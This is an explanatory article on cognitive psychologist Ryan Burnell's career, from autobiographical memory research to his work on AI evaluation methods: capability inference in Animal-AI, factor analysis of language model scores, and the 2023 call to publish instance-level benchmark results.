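# Ryan Burnell's career and his work on AI evaluation

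## From memory research in New Zealand to Google DeepMind

Ryan Burnell is a cognitive psychologist who trained in New Zealand and now designs ways of testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the Gemini models. He wrote his PhD on human memory, then moved into AI through research posts in London and Cambridge. Most of his AI work is about what people can justifiably conclude about a system from its test results. Regulators, hospitals and companies need to know this because they have to judge whether a system is safe without seeing it in every situation where it will be used.

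Much of the evidence they rely on comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing and comparing AI systems. Suppose a phone app names mushrooms from photographs, and its makers test it on 1,000 pictures that rival apps have also attempted. The set of pictures is the benchmark, and each picture is an instance. If the app names 950 correctly, the makers can advertise an aggregate score of 95%, which summarises performance over all the instances. A forager would also want to know whether the fifty mistakes were on blurred photographs of harmless species or on death caps, but the score is the same either way.

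In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues criticised the AI field's reliance on aggregate scores. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues proposed a way to compare AI with people one cognitive ability at a time.

### Memory research

Burnell's CV lists an honours degree in psychology, with a minor in computer science, from Victoria University of Wellington in 2016, and a PhD in psychology from the University of Waikato in 2021. He moved to Waikato to work with the memory researcher Maryanne Garry, and told the university for a graduate profile that doing his PhD with her was "a no-brainer". Garry supervised the thesis, and a second psychologist, Rachel Zajac, later joined the supervision panel. The same profile describes him as a self-confessed maths nerd who ended up studying people far more than he had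 expected.

The thesis is about autobiographical memories, which are people's memories of particular events in their own lives, and what those memories do for them, which psychologists call a memory's "function". The most widely accepted account lists three functions. A memory can direct behaviour. For example, someone who parked in an unusual place this morning needs to remember doing so, because general knowledge of where they normally park would lead them to the wrong spot. A memory can also support a sense of self, as when remembering long hours spent finishing a project leads someone to think of herself as hard-working. Finally, sharing a memory can bring people closer.

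Earlier researchers had mostly looked at how memories help people, but Burnell also looked at how they harm them. For example, remembering a failed exam might lead someone to give up on a career or believe they are stupid, and endlessly complaining about it might exhaust their friends. In *Empirical support for the adaptive and maladaptive functions of autobiographical memory*, Burnell (2021) found over four sets of experiments that positive memories mostly helped people, while negative ones both helped and harmed them.

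One set of experiments examined memories that people have stopped believing. A participant described a piece of metal flying into his eye during home renovations. Doctors had said they could not remove it. Some years later another doctor found no metal, and the man realised that the accident had never happened, yet he could still picture it vividly. In *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*, Burnell, Nash and colleagues (2022) called these memories "retracted" and investigated whether they still affect people.

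They recruited volunteers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the first experiment, 106 of 377 people said they had a retracted memory. Those people described the memory and rated, from 1 to 7, how much it helped and harmed them, using statements such as "This memory guides my thinking and behavior in ways that help me". The other 271 did the same for a childhood memory they still believed.

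The retracted memories came from an average age of about 14 and the believed ones from about 6. This was a flaw in the comparison, because a more recent event may matter more to someone's present life whether or not they believe it happened. The second experiment narrowed the age gap, and the third closed it by having each person with a retracted memory also describe a believed one from the same age.

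| Experiment | Who rated the memories | Helpful: retracted / believed | Harmful: retracted / believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 people (retracted), 271 others (believed) | 3.06 / 3.18 | 2.49 / 2.18 |
| 2 | 101 people (retracted), 282 others (believed) | 2.97 / 3.35 | 2.32 / 2.23 |
| 3 | 321 people, one memory of each kind | 3.00 / 3.74 | 2.27 / 2.26 |

The two kinds of memory never differed reliably in how harmful they were. The difference in how helpful they were grew from one experiment to the next, and in the second and third it was larger than chance would readily explain. A fourth experiment, with 298 people and a more detailed questionnaire, compared memories people merely doubted with memories they believed and found no difference in helpfulness.

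Burnell and colleagues concluded that a memory can affect someone who no longer believes it, and the ratings support that. They also wrote that retracted memories serve functions "to a similar degree" as believed ones, but the third experiment, the best matched of the first three, is less consistent with that claim. How strongly a person relives an event may predict the memory's helpfulness better than belief does. In the third and fourth experiments, memories with a stronger sense of reliving were rated more helpful, at least for guiding behaviour and supporting a sense of self.

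These findings rely on self-reports, and people may not know how a memory influences them. The paper proposes a tougher test that draws on an earlier study, in which other researchers convinced volunteers that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it. The volunteers then found asparagus more appealing. Someone could plant such a memory, tell the volunteers that it is false, and check whether they still find asparagus more appealing.

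By the time the memory papers appeared, Burnell had left the field for Imperial College London. He was a research associate in its Dyson School of Design Engineering from 2020 to 2021, where he studied how people respond to technology and public policy. In May 2021, Porat, Burnell and colleagues surveyed 681 people in the UK and 677 in Israel for *"Vaccine Passports" May Backfire* (2021). Israel already required a "green pass", proof of vaccination or recovery from COVID-19, for entry to places such as gyms and restaurants, while the UK had no such scheme.

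Respondents who felt more forced to get vaccinated were less willing to do it, and that feeling was 0.62 points higher in Israel on a five-point scale. Porat and colleagues took this as a sign that passports might discourage some people from getting vaccinated. The survey cannot establish this because, as they acknowledge, the two countries also differed in their health messages and social pressures. People who distrust a vaccine for other reasons would presumably also feel more coerced by a pass.

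### RECOG-AI and the tests psychologists use

In 2021 Burnell joined the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, where he was a research associate until 2023. He worked on a project called Robust Evaluation of Cognitive Capabilities and Generality in Artificial Intelligence (RECOG-AI). DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded the project for two years.

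The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *RECOG-AI* page divides the project into three parts. In the first, researchers would build a framework that links abstract capabilities to individual test items. For example, a system with object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight, should have skills such as finding a reward hidden behind something. Each skill would be measured by several tests, and each test would have many superficially different versions. The researchers hoped to infer whether a system has the capability from its pattern of passes and failures across all the tests.

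For the second part, they would work out what the tasks in existing benchmarks demand, which may differ from what their designers intended. The third part was a new benchmark in Animal-AI, a virtual 3D environment where researchers test artificial agents on the kinds of puzzles that psychologists give animals.

Two senior colleagues at the centre, from different fields, shaped this work. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist from the Universitat Politècnica de València, has spent much of his career on measuring intelligence in machines and published the book *The Measure of All Minds* in 2017. He is careful to distinguish performance, meaning how well a system did on the items it was given, from capability, meaning what it is able to do. He and several hundred others co-authored the paper on BIG-bench, a large benchmark for language models. The paper's title includes the word "capabilities",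 but he remarks on his website that "we do not measure capabilities (only performance) there despite the title".

Lucy Cheke is an experimental psychologist with a background in animal cognition. According to the OECD's *Lucy Cheke* profile, she adapted a task designed for birds that hide food to detect memory problems in people. The task tests memory for what happened, where and when. She has done similar work with a causal reasoning task first made for rooks. Comparing rooks with people raises the question of whether a task measures the same thing in both, and this is a greater concern with a computer program. The OECD describes her interest as the "pattern, rather than sum, of performance", which could also summarize RECOG-AI.

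Burnell brought experimental design to the group. In 2022, he, Cheke, Hernández-Orallo and their colleague Danaja Rutar presented a paper in London on developing a cognitive framework for AI evaluation.

Kozzy Voudouris, who wrote several papers with Burnell at Cambridge, uses a story from the nineteenth-century naturalist George Romanes in a blog post to explain what a psychologist's habits could add to AI evaluation, a field that already had plenty of tests. A cat learned to open a door by hanging from the handle with one paw, pressing the latch with the other and pushing at the doorpost with her hind legs. She may have understood the latch, copied people she had watched, or found the right movements by trial and error.

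Changing the door might show whether the cat understands latches or has memorised a routine, but watching her open the same door again will not. She should cope with a slightly different latch if she understands how latches work, but probably not if she has memorised a routine. If she has learned to associate the routine with a green door, painting the door red could be enough to stop her from opening it.

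Researchers have run the equivalent experiment on language models. The original task described a bag full of popcorn with a label reading "chocolate", and a character who reads the label without looking inside. Several models correctly inferred that the character would expect chocolate, and some people took this as evidence that the models could reason about beliefs. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, but the models he tested still answered chocolate. Those were early models, and later ones may well pass. Even so, the first result alone could not show whether a model was tracking beliefs or had learned how such stories usually go.

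Psychology's classic tests can mislead when given to AI models. They are on the internet, so a model may have seen them, answers included, during training. A machine may also be able to solve a puzzle without the kind of reasoning a four-year-old would need. The method behind the tests therefore probably transfers best. A researcher lists the rival explanations for a result, then varies the test items until the explanations predict different results. Burnell had done much the same in his memory research when he matched the ages of the believed and retracted memories. At Cambridge he and his colleagues applied the approach in the Animal-AI studies, and he also used factor analysis, a statistical method long familiar to psychologists, to look for a few underlying abilities in language models' scores.

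### The Turing Institute and Google DeepMind

Burnell moved to the Alan Turing Institute in London in 2023 as a senior research associate in its Foundational AI team, where he stayed for less than a year. While there, he helped organise a meeting on evaluating frontier models, the most advanced systems of the day. That year he also won a grant from TAILOR, a European research network for trustworthy AI, to adapt BIG-bench and another large benchmark, HELM, so that researchers could use them to infer the cognitive capabilities of language models. This work was similar to the second part of RECOG-AI but focused on language models.

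Burnell argued in a talk for the Universitat Politècnica de València that robust evaluation of general-purpose AI needs more attention to the theories and experimental methods of cognitive psychology. At a workshop in Valencia, he moderated a discussion between Cheke, the computer scientist Peter Flach, and Joel Leibo of DeepMind, one of his co-authors on the *Science* article about reporting.

Later in 2023 he joined Google DeepMind's Gemini team. His homepage describes his focus as "human data and cognitive evaluations" and his aim as using cognitive science to help build AI systems that are more capable, robust and safe. So he now helps build models as well as test them, at one of the companies whose results outsiders have to interpret.

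The first large release he lists is Gemini 1.5, a family of models from 2024 that take in text, images, sound and video. Its main advance was the ability to handle millions of tokens (the small pieces into which a model breaks its input) at once. Burnell reports near-perfect recall on tests of retrieving information from very long inputs, and better results than earlier systems at answering questions about long documents and videos.

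Burnell describes his part only as a contribution. In his CV he cites the technical report with his name third, after Georgiev and Lei, but the order of names in such a large team is weak evidence of who did what. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) also lists him among its many contributors.

Burnell's listed job title varies with the age of the source. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence still lists him at the Turing Institute, which he left in 2023, while his CV lists him as a Senior Research Scientist at Google DeepMind. His latest title is probably Staff Research Scientist in the Gemini evaluations team, which appears in an undated University of Cambridge notice for a talk on *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the framework he and his colleagues published in 2026. The notice lists Hernández-Orallo as the contact for the talk.

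## Working out what a system can do from its pattern of successes and failures

*Not a Number* (2022), by Burnell, Burden and colleagues, illustrates Hernández-Orallo's distinction between performance and capability with the example of an artificial agent that has to find its way to a reward. Suppose the agent succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. If testers add 1,000 trials in which the reward lies directly in front of it, and it passes them all, its success rate rises to about 95%, although it navigates no better than before.

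A system's performance depends on the test instances, so a score alone doesn't show its capability. Researchers have to infer that from which instances the system passed and how demanding they were. In 2022 and 2023, Burnell co-wrote two papers that base this inference on a theory of what makes a task hard, and one that bases it on the scores of many systems.

### Features that make a task hard

*Not a Number* opens with two self-driving cars that complete the same share of journeys safely. One struggles only on winding roads in heavy fog, while the other crashes now and then in any weather. The owner of the first car can leave it at home on foggy days, but no such precaution helps with the second.

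To find patterns like these, a tester first lists the features of the instances. Relevant features, such as fog, are those that theory or knowledge of the field suggests should make the task harder. Irrelevant ones, such as the colour of an obstacle, should make no difference, and a system whose results depend on them is fragile. Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task, since colour matters if the object is a traffic light. The tester then records the value of every feature for every instance, plots success against the features, and builds a model that predicts results on new instances.

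Burnell and colleagues tried this on the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which developers entered agents without seeing the puzzles. They used the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, where the agent only had to reach a reward in an open arena. The relevant features were the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of or behind the agent, while its colour and whether it was to the left or right were irrelevant.

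Success had a correlation of -0.20 with the reward's distance, -0.19 with the reward being behind the agent and -0.13 with the reward being small, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one. All three correlations are weak, and the one for size was not much stronger than the one for colour (-0.08). Rewards behind the agent also tended to be further away (a correlation of 0.66), so it is hard to say which of the two made the task harder.

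Those figures pool 68 very different agents, so the team also drew an "agent characteristic grid" for each one. Distance runs along one axis and size along the other, and the shade of each cell shows the agent's success rate at that distance and size. Averaging the cells gives a capability score that weights them equally. The 1,000 easy trials in the navigation example would all fall in one corner of such a grid, so their large number would give them no extra weight in the score.

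Two agents, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar success rates but very different grids. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, and less well as rewards got smaller or farther away. Sparklemotion's successes and failures were scattered across the grid, and it did much better with rewards on one side than on the other. Burnell and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru may be the better agent to deploy because its user would know when to trust it.

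The capability score added little to the plain success rate on this data, since the two had a correlation of 0.96. Prediction is a better test of the method. The team used three quarters of the results to predict the remaining quarter.

| Basis of the prediction | Wrong predictions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict success | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Success rate of all agents together | 48.0% | 24.8% |
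| Each agent's own success rate | 33.6% | 17.6% |
| Agent's identity and all features | 19.7% | 14.8% |
| Agent's identity and the three relevant features | 20.6% | 15.4% |

The three relevant features did almost as well as the full set, which supports the choice of features. But the fall from 33.6% to 20.6% probably overstates the gain. Predicting from the overall success rate did worse than always predicting success, which can only happen if some of the predictions were random guesses weighted by the success rate. Always predicting each agent's more common result would have been a tougher baseline. Mean squared error, which measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the actual results, avoids this problem and fell less, from 17.6% to 15.4%.

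Each grid shows only two features, so it can miss a case where rain is harmless unless there is also fog and heavy traffic. This limit matters more as tasks get more complicated. Someone also has to annotate every instance, which is expensive for a large benchmark.

### Why did it fail?

Even a well-annotated failure can have several possible causes. For example, an agent might see a reward disappear behind one of three walls and not fetch it. It may lack object permanence, and so not realise that the reward is still there. It may have forgotten which wall to look behind, or it may be unable to get over the ramps on the way. If the same agent can handle difficult routes and passes memory tests, a lack of object permanence becomes the most likely cause.

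Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, turned this reasoning into a statistical method. Burnell was one of the co-authors. The researchers write down how they think abilities and task demands combine to produce a pass or a failure, in a diagram they call a measurement layout. For the simple Animal-AI tasks, it amounts to roughly this:

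chance of passing = s(navigation ability − navigation demand) × s(visual ability − visual demand)

Here, s is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A distant reward raises the navigation demand, and a small one raises the visual demand. The formula multiplies the two parts because neither ability can make up for the other. An agent with a 90% chance of steering to a reward but a 10% chance of seeing it should pass about 9% of the time. The full version also accounts for unexplained noise and a preference for left or right.

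The computer then starts with a wide range of possible abilities and finds the ones that would make the agent's actual passes and failures probable. This produces a profile of the agent's abilities, each with a margin of uncertainty, and requires no data from any other agent.

The team inferred profiles for the 68 competition agents from 69 tasks. They estimated Juohmaru's navigation ability at 2.50 and Sparklemotion's at 0.40, on a scale that ends at 5.3. Juohmaru passed 54% of these tasks and Sparklemotion 36%, so the two may have differed in ability more than the earlier comparison implied. The estimates were rough, with a standard deviation of 1.08 on Juohmaru's navigation score. Still, for agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the time, the profiles predicted unseen results better than the success rate did. The results of agents that almost always pass or almost always fail vary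 little, which leaves less for a profile to explain.

Burden and colleagues couldn't check the profiles directly because nobody knew the competition agents' true abilities, so they split into two teams. One team created 30 synthetic agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on a large set of object permanence tasks. The other had to work out the agents' profiles from the results alone.

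The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that had object permanence but one specific weakness elsewhere. It could not spot the "fraudsters", agents that imitate object permanence with a trick such as going to where the reward was last visible. Another agent had reliable object permanence only in tasks with cups. The layout did not account for the type of task, so the team wrongly concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and was bad at handling platforms, which the cup tasks did not include.

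Bayesian triangulation can thus only choose among explanations its designers thought to include. The failure with the fraudsters is more serious, because evaluators need to catch tricks that pass for capabilities. Both teams also knew the test battery well, so outsiders might have done worse.

### Factor analysis of language models

Distance and size are obvious candidates for what makes a reward hard to fetch, but it is much less obvious what makes one question harder than another for a language model. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues therefore started from the scores and used factor analysis to look for abilities.

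The method relies on correlations across many systems. If models that do well on one arithmetic test also do well on another, while their scores for summarising articles vary separately, the arithmetic tests may share an underlying ability. Factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of a few such abilities, or factors, plus error. The researchers then name each factor by looking at the tasks whose scores depend on it most.

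Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from the HELM benchmark. The models are from 2020 to early 2023, mostly of the GPT-3 generation, so the results are dated. Three factors explained 82% of the variance in the scores.

| Factor | Typical tasks | Share of variance | Correlation with model size | Correlation with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Answering questions about a passage, summarising news | 33% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
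| Language modelling | Predicting the next piece of text | 31% | 0.49 | -0.50 |
| Reasoning | Mathematics problems, abstract patterns | 17% | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests and answer questions, was associated with better reasoning and worse language modelling. This makes sense because the extra training pulls a model away from simply predicting text. Burnell and colleagues concluded that improving one ability may damage another.

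A few models strongly influenced these results. The three smaller InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, scored -4.00, -1.65 and -0.99 on language modelling, where 0 is about average. The two largest scored 0.45 and 0.47, better than the untuned GPT-3 model of the same size. The paper raises the possibility that tuning hurt only small models. The same two large models scored above 3 on reasoning, while no other model scored above 1.04. Because the reasoning results depend so heavily on two closely related models, the evidence for a separate reasoning ability is weaker than the 82% suggests.

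The statistical fit was also poor. The comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.70, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) was 0.26. Social scientists usually want a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of no more than 0.10, as Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit from so few models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples. It again produced three factors, made up of mostly the same tasks. This suggests that the result does not depend heavily on the choice of statistical method, but both analyses used the same 29 models, so they cannot show that other models would have the same three abilities.

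Burnell and his co-authors acknowledged other limits. Naming factors is partly subjective, and Burnell had labelled the tasks by the ability they seemed to need. HELM's designers had often built tasks around a format, such as question answering, rather than a cognitive demand. The analysis could not detect abilities that the tasks never tested, such as writing poetry.

A year earlier, *Not a Number* had advised that features should come from theory "rather than being latent factors from a population of systems". The factor analysis used latent factors despite this advice, but it was presented as a starting point for a field that had no theory yet.

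The strongest criticism came from the ADeLe Team, which was promoting a rival method and includes Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the factor analysis. In a 2026 technical blog post titled *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, the team argued that factor analysis needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests, and that AI research has neither.

The factors found depend on which models are sampled, because factor analysis detects only differences between them. If every model in the sample can spell, spelling explains none of those differences and never appears as a factor, even though the models have the ability. The same happens if none of them can spell. This doesn't matter much for humans, because the structure of their abilities changes slowly, but developers replace AI models within months. The ADeLe Team saw a sign of this problem in the literature, where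 different researchers had found one, two and three factors.

### Is one general factor enough?

Several larger studies have found a single dominant factor. Kearns describes a 2024 analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac in which one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance across 591 models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. They attribute this partly to a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

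Kearns suspects that such factors mostly reflect model size. Bigger models do better at almost everything, so size alone could make all the scores rise and fall together. When Kearns accounted for size separately in the analysis, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. But in Ilić and Gignac's data, size explained only about a quarter of the variation in the general factor, so it cannot be the full explanation.

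The most direct test is *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. One general factor predicted results left out of the analysis fairly well, scoring 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95, so the general factor explains much of the pattern but not all of it. The extra factors may reflect quirks of the benchmarks as much as distinct abilities, and many models on the leaderboard are variants of the same few originals.

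In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues gave each model one capability number and found that it predicted benchmark scores well, but they acknowledged that it could not fully describe a model. Using nearly the same data, Greg Burnham had found a second component that combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models at the time. One number is often enough to rank models overall, but someone choosing a model to read medical scans would also need to know about the second component.

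### The General Scales study

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) returned to choosing features from theory in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and made the approach work for language models. *Nature* published the study in April 2026. Burnell is not an author of the preprint or the *Nature* version, but the study cites his papers, and his former collaborators Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and Burden worked on it.

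The researchers defined 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, or coping with an unusual question. Each scale runs from 0 to 5+. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. This removes most of the annotation work that had limited *Not a Number*. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's grades agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

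A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for natural science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The estimate also uses only that model's own results, so new models cannot change it.

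Grading the questions also exposed problems with the benchmarks. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also required a good deal of several other abilities, so a system could score low mainly because it was weak in those.

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor whose only inputs were a question's demand levels and how easy its answer was to guess. On the same 0.5-to-1 measure, the predictors averaged 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.69. Using demand levels therefore helped most on unfamiliar material, where evaluators most need good predictions.

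That advantage almost vanished for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, at 0.71 against 0.70 on unfamiliar benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which must matter more now because current models are far stronger than o1. This progress also dates one of the study's headline findings. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) summed it up as "AI can reason – but only to a point", but that point was where models from 2025 and earlier began to fail.

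The 18 scales predict success well, but they may not correspond to 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their dimensions predicted success about as well as the full set, and the ADeLe Team later wrote that the initial choice of categories is "not that relevant" as long as researchers test how well it predicts. The results are a good reason to record what each question demands, but a different list of abilities might have worked just as well.

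## The 2023 call to publish detailed evaluation results

Burnell could distinguish Juohmaru from Sparklemotion because he had each agent's result on every task. People outside the laboratory or company that ran a test rarely have such detailed results. In a policy article in *Science* on 14 April 2023, Burnell and colleagues called on the whole field to publish them. The 16 authors included psychologists, computer scientists and researchers at Google and DeepMind.

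Burnell and his coauthors point out that people already use AI in driving and medical diagnosis, where a mistake can be devastating. To decide where a system is safe to use, people need to know where it fails. Aggregate scores hide this, and researchers rarely publish the results for each test instance that would reveal it. The paper therefore calls on researchers to break down their scores and release the results behind them.

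Burnell and his colleagues accept that aggregate scores are useful for comparing systems quickly. But averaging also involves judgements that researchers seldom explain. BIG-bench, for example, has more than 200 tasks, and a simple average across them gives a task about sports as much weight as one about causal reasoning.

### What the averages hid

The article's main example is Face++, a commercial system that labels faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested it and two rivals on photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments. Face++ was right 90% of the time.

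| Group | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Breaking results down by the wrong features can still hide the worst failures. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker faces and 21.3% for women. Its 34.5% error rate for darker-skinned women appears only when the results are broken down by both skin colour and sex.

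Photographs from some parliaments were sharper than those from others, which might have explained the gap, so *Gender Shades* also reports separate results for South Africa, whose photographs were of consistent quality. In those results, Face++ misclassified 36% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned people.

Burnell and colleagues add that the score depends on the mix of faces, much as the navigating agent's success rate depended on its mix of trials. On lighter faces alone, Face++ was 95.3% accurate, compared with 90% on all the faces, and IBM's system was 96.8% accurate, compared with 87.9%.

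The case is strong evidence that averages mislead, but weaker evidence for releasing instance-level results. Buolamwini and Gebru collected new photographs and had the skin types labelled, rather than relying on the companies' records, partly because existing collections contained so few dark-skinned women. In one collection, IJB-A, the share was 4.4%. Even if a company had published its result on every IJB-A photograph, outsiders would have had little evidence of how well its system worked on dark-skinned women.

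In the second case, McKinney and colleagues (2020) found in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* that their system outperformed all six radiologists it was compared with. They measured how reliably each reader rated scans with cancer as more suspicious than scans without it, and the system beat the average radiologist by 11.5 percentage points. Yet it missed several cancers that all six radiologists had caught. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* shows one of them, a dense mass in the right breast. The researchers could not easily explain these misses, and Burnell and colleagues took them as a sign that human and AI readers could complement each other.

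*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023), a much larger study, supports this. Researchers ran an AI system on 249,402 screenings from Denmark. At one setting, it was about as accurate as the first radiologist to read each scan. It found 1,273 cancers and the radiologists found 1,291, but the two sets differed. The AI system found more of the cancers that came to light between screenings (117, against the radiologists' 39) and fewer of those the screening programme had caught. This difference is partly because the radiologists' own readings determined which cancers the programme caught. Still, a hospital that saw only the two totals would not know that using both might find more cancers than using either alone.

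In the third case, image classifiers got the right answer for the wrong reason. Researchers call this the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. One classifier was excellent at sorting pictures into categories such as "ship" and "horse", but it relied on the background or on watermarks naming the picture's source.

Burnell and colleagues call instance-level analysis essential for catching such tricks, but it may not be enough. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, 2019) used techniques for explaining a system's decisions, which require access to the system. If every horse picture in a test has a watermark, a list of right and wrong answers will look just as good whether the system recognises the horses or the watermark. Outsiders would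 also need the pictures, including some of horses without watermarks.

### The source of the 4% figure

The article cites a "recent analysis" to show that researchers rarely release instance-level results: only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported them. *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018), the analysis in question, covered 400 papers from two conference series, IJCAI (2013 and 2016) and AAAI (2014 and 2016). Of these, 325 were empirical, and for about a dozen of those the researchers had shared the output of the experiment, such as the classes or decisions a system had produced.

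The survey measured roughly what the article needed, but its newest papers were seven years old by 2023 and predated the large language models that had made the problem more pressing. It also covered only conference papers, so it doesn't show how often companies release results with their products.

The claim was probably still true in 2023. Burnell and colleagues point out that researchers could share code and data on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face but rarely put instance-level results there. They had little reason to, because cleaning and maintaining the files earns no credit, and someone else might use them to find a flaw or publish a discovery first. Conferences also set tight page limits and reward whoever beats the previous best score. In the University of Leeds' *More transparency needed about merits of AI*, Burnell blamed this culture for "a fixation on improving aggregate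 metrics".

### The four guidelines

The article sets out four guidelines, which the makers of the mushroom app from earlier could follow like this:

| Guideline | What the app's makers would do |
|---|---|
| Break down performance by features that affect it, and explain any averaging | Report accuracy separately for deadly and harmless species, and for sharp and blurred photographs |
| Build benchmarks around specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically and label them | Photograph each species at several ages and in different light, and record both for every picture |
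| Release all recorded results for every instance | Publish the app's answer for each of the 1,000 pictures, and how long it took |
| Release information about every instance | Publish the correct name for each picture, along with its labels |

For a robot or a game-playing agent, the recorded results would include its sequence of actions, which can reveal its strategy. Labels let other people use old results to answer new questions. On one spatial reasoning benchmark whose designers had varied the concepts systematically, researchers found that AI systems did much worse on problems about boundaries than on problems about tops and bottoms, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

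The benchmark guideline is the most demanding. AI researchers often create a test by randomly setting aside part of a large dataset. If the dataset contains very few death caps, the test will too, and careful reporting can't make up for that.

Burnell and colleagues want journals and conferences to ask for breakdowns and instance-level results, and to consider relaxing their page limits. Results could have their own identifiers, so that researchers who share them get credit when others use them. Funders could make releasing results a condition of a grant. Companies could publish instance-level results whenever a preprint or press release reports an evaluation, and policymakers could write the requirement into safety standards. Burnell and colleagues suggest starting with MINIMAR, a proposed reporting standard for medical AI.

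Most of these measures work best on academics, as co-author Melanie Mitchell acknowledges in the Santa Fe Institute's *Rethinking how we report AI research* (2023). Because so much AI development happens in industry, she thinks the next step may be regulatory approval, with tests like those the US Food and Drug Administration requires for medical products.

### Labour, privacy and small samples

One objection to publishing detailed results is that labelling thousands of instances is slow and deciding which labels matter takes expertise. Burnell and his co-authors reply that unlabelled results are still worth releasing, as long as other researchers can access the test items and label them themselves. Statistical models can also help find the features that predict failure. The objection has weakened since 2023 because language models can now do much of the labelling, as GPT-4o did for the General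 Scales study.

Privacy is a harder obstacle to publishing results. Burnell and his coauthors accept that some results have to stay private, but they think most do not, and they point out that psychology and medicine have made progress on sharing despite handling far more sensitive data. Most language benchmarks contain no personal records, unlike collections of patients' scans, which may be impossible to release.

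The statistical objection is that slicing up the results leaves few instances in each slice. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. The 95% margin of error on that figure is roughly

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / number of instances)

which comes to about 2 percentage points for 1,000 instances and about 8 for 50. A system that scores 90% overall could therefore score 82% on some group of 50 by bad luck.

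Looking at many slices makes this worse. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Burnell and colleagues recommend using large and varied test sets, choosing the important features in advance, and correcting for the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 20 and counts a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.25% of the time. This brings the overall risk of a false alarm back to about 5% but makes real differences easier to miss.

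The Face++ finding holds up under this kind of scrutiny. The photographs included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the 34.5% error rate for them has a margin of error of about 6 points, much smaller than the gap of more than 30 points with lighter-skinned men.

Recent work on breast screening shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from small numbers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), an AI system missed 8 of 95 cancers, and 7 of those 8 (88%) were masses, compared with 47% of the 15 cancers that at least one human first reader missed. This suggests that the system had particular trouble with masses, but eight cancers are too few to establish a weakness. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025), masses made up similar shares of the 210 cancers missed by AI (40.5%) and the 154 missed by people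 (41.6%). The two studies looked at different patients, so both results could be right.

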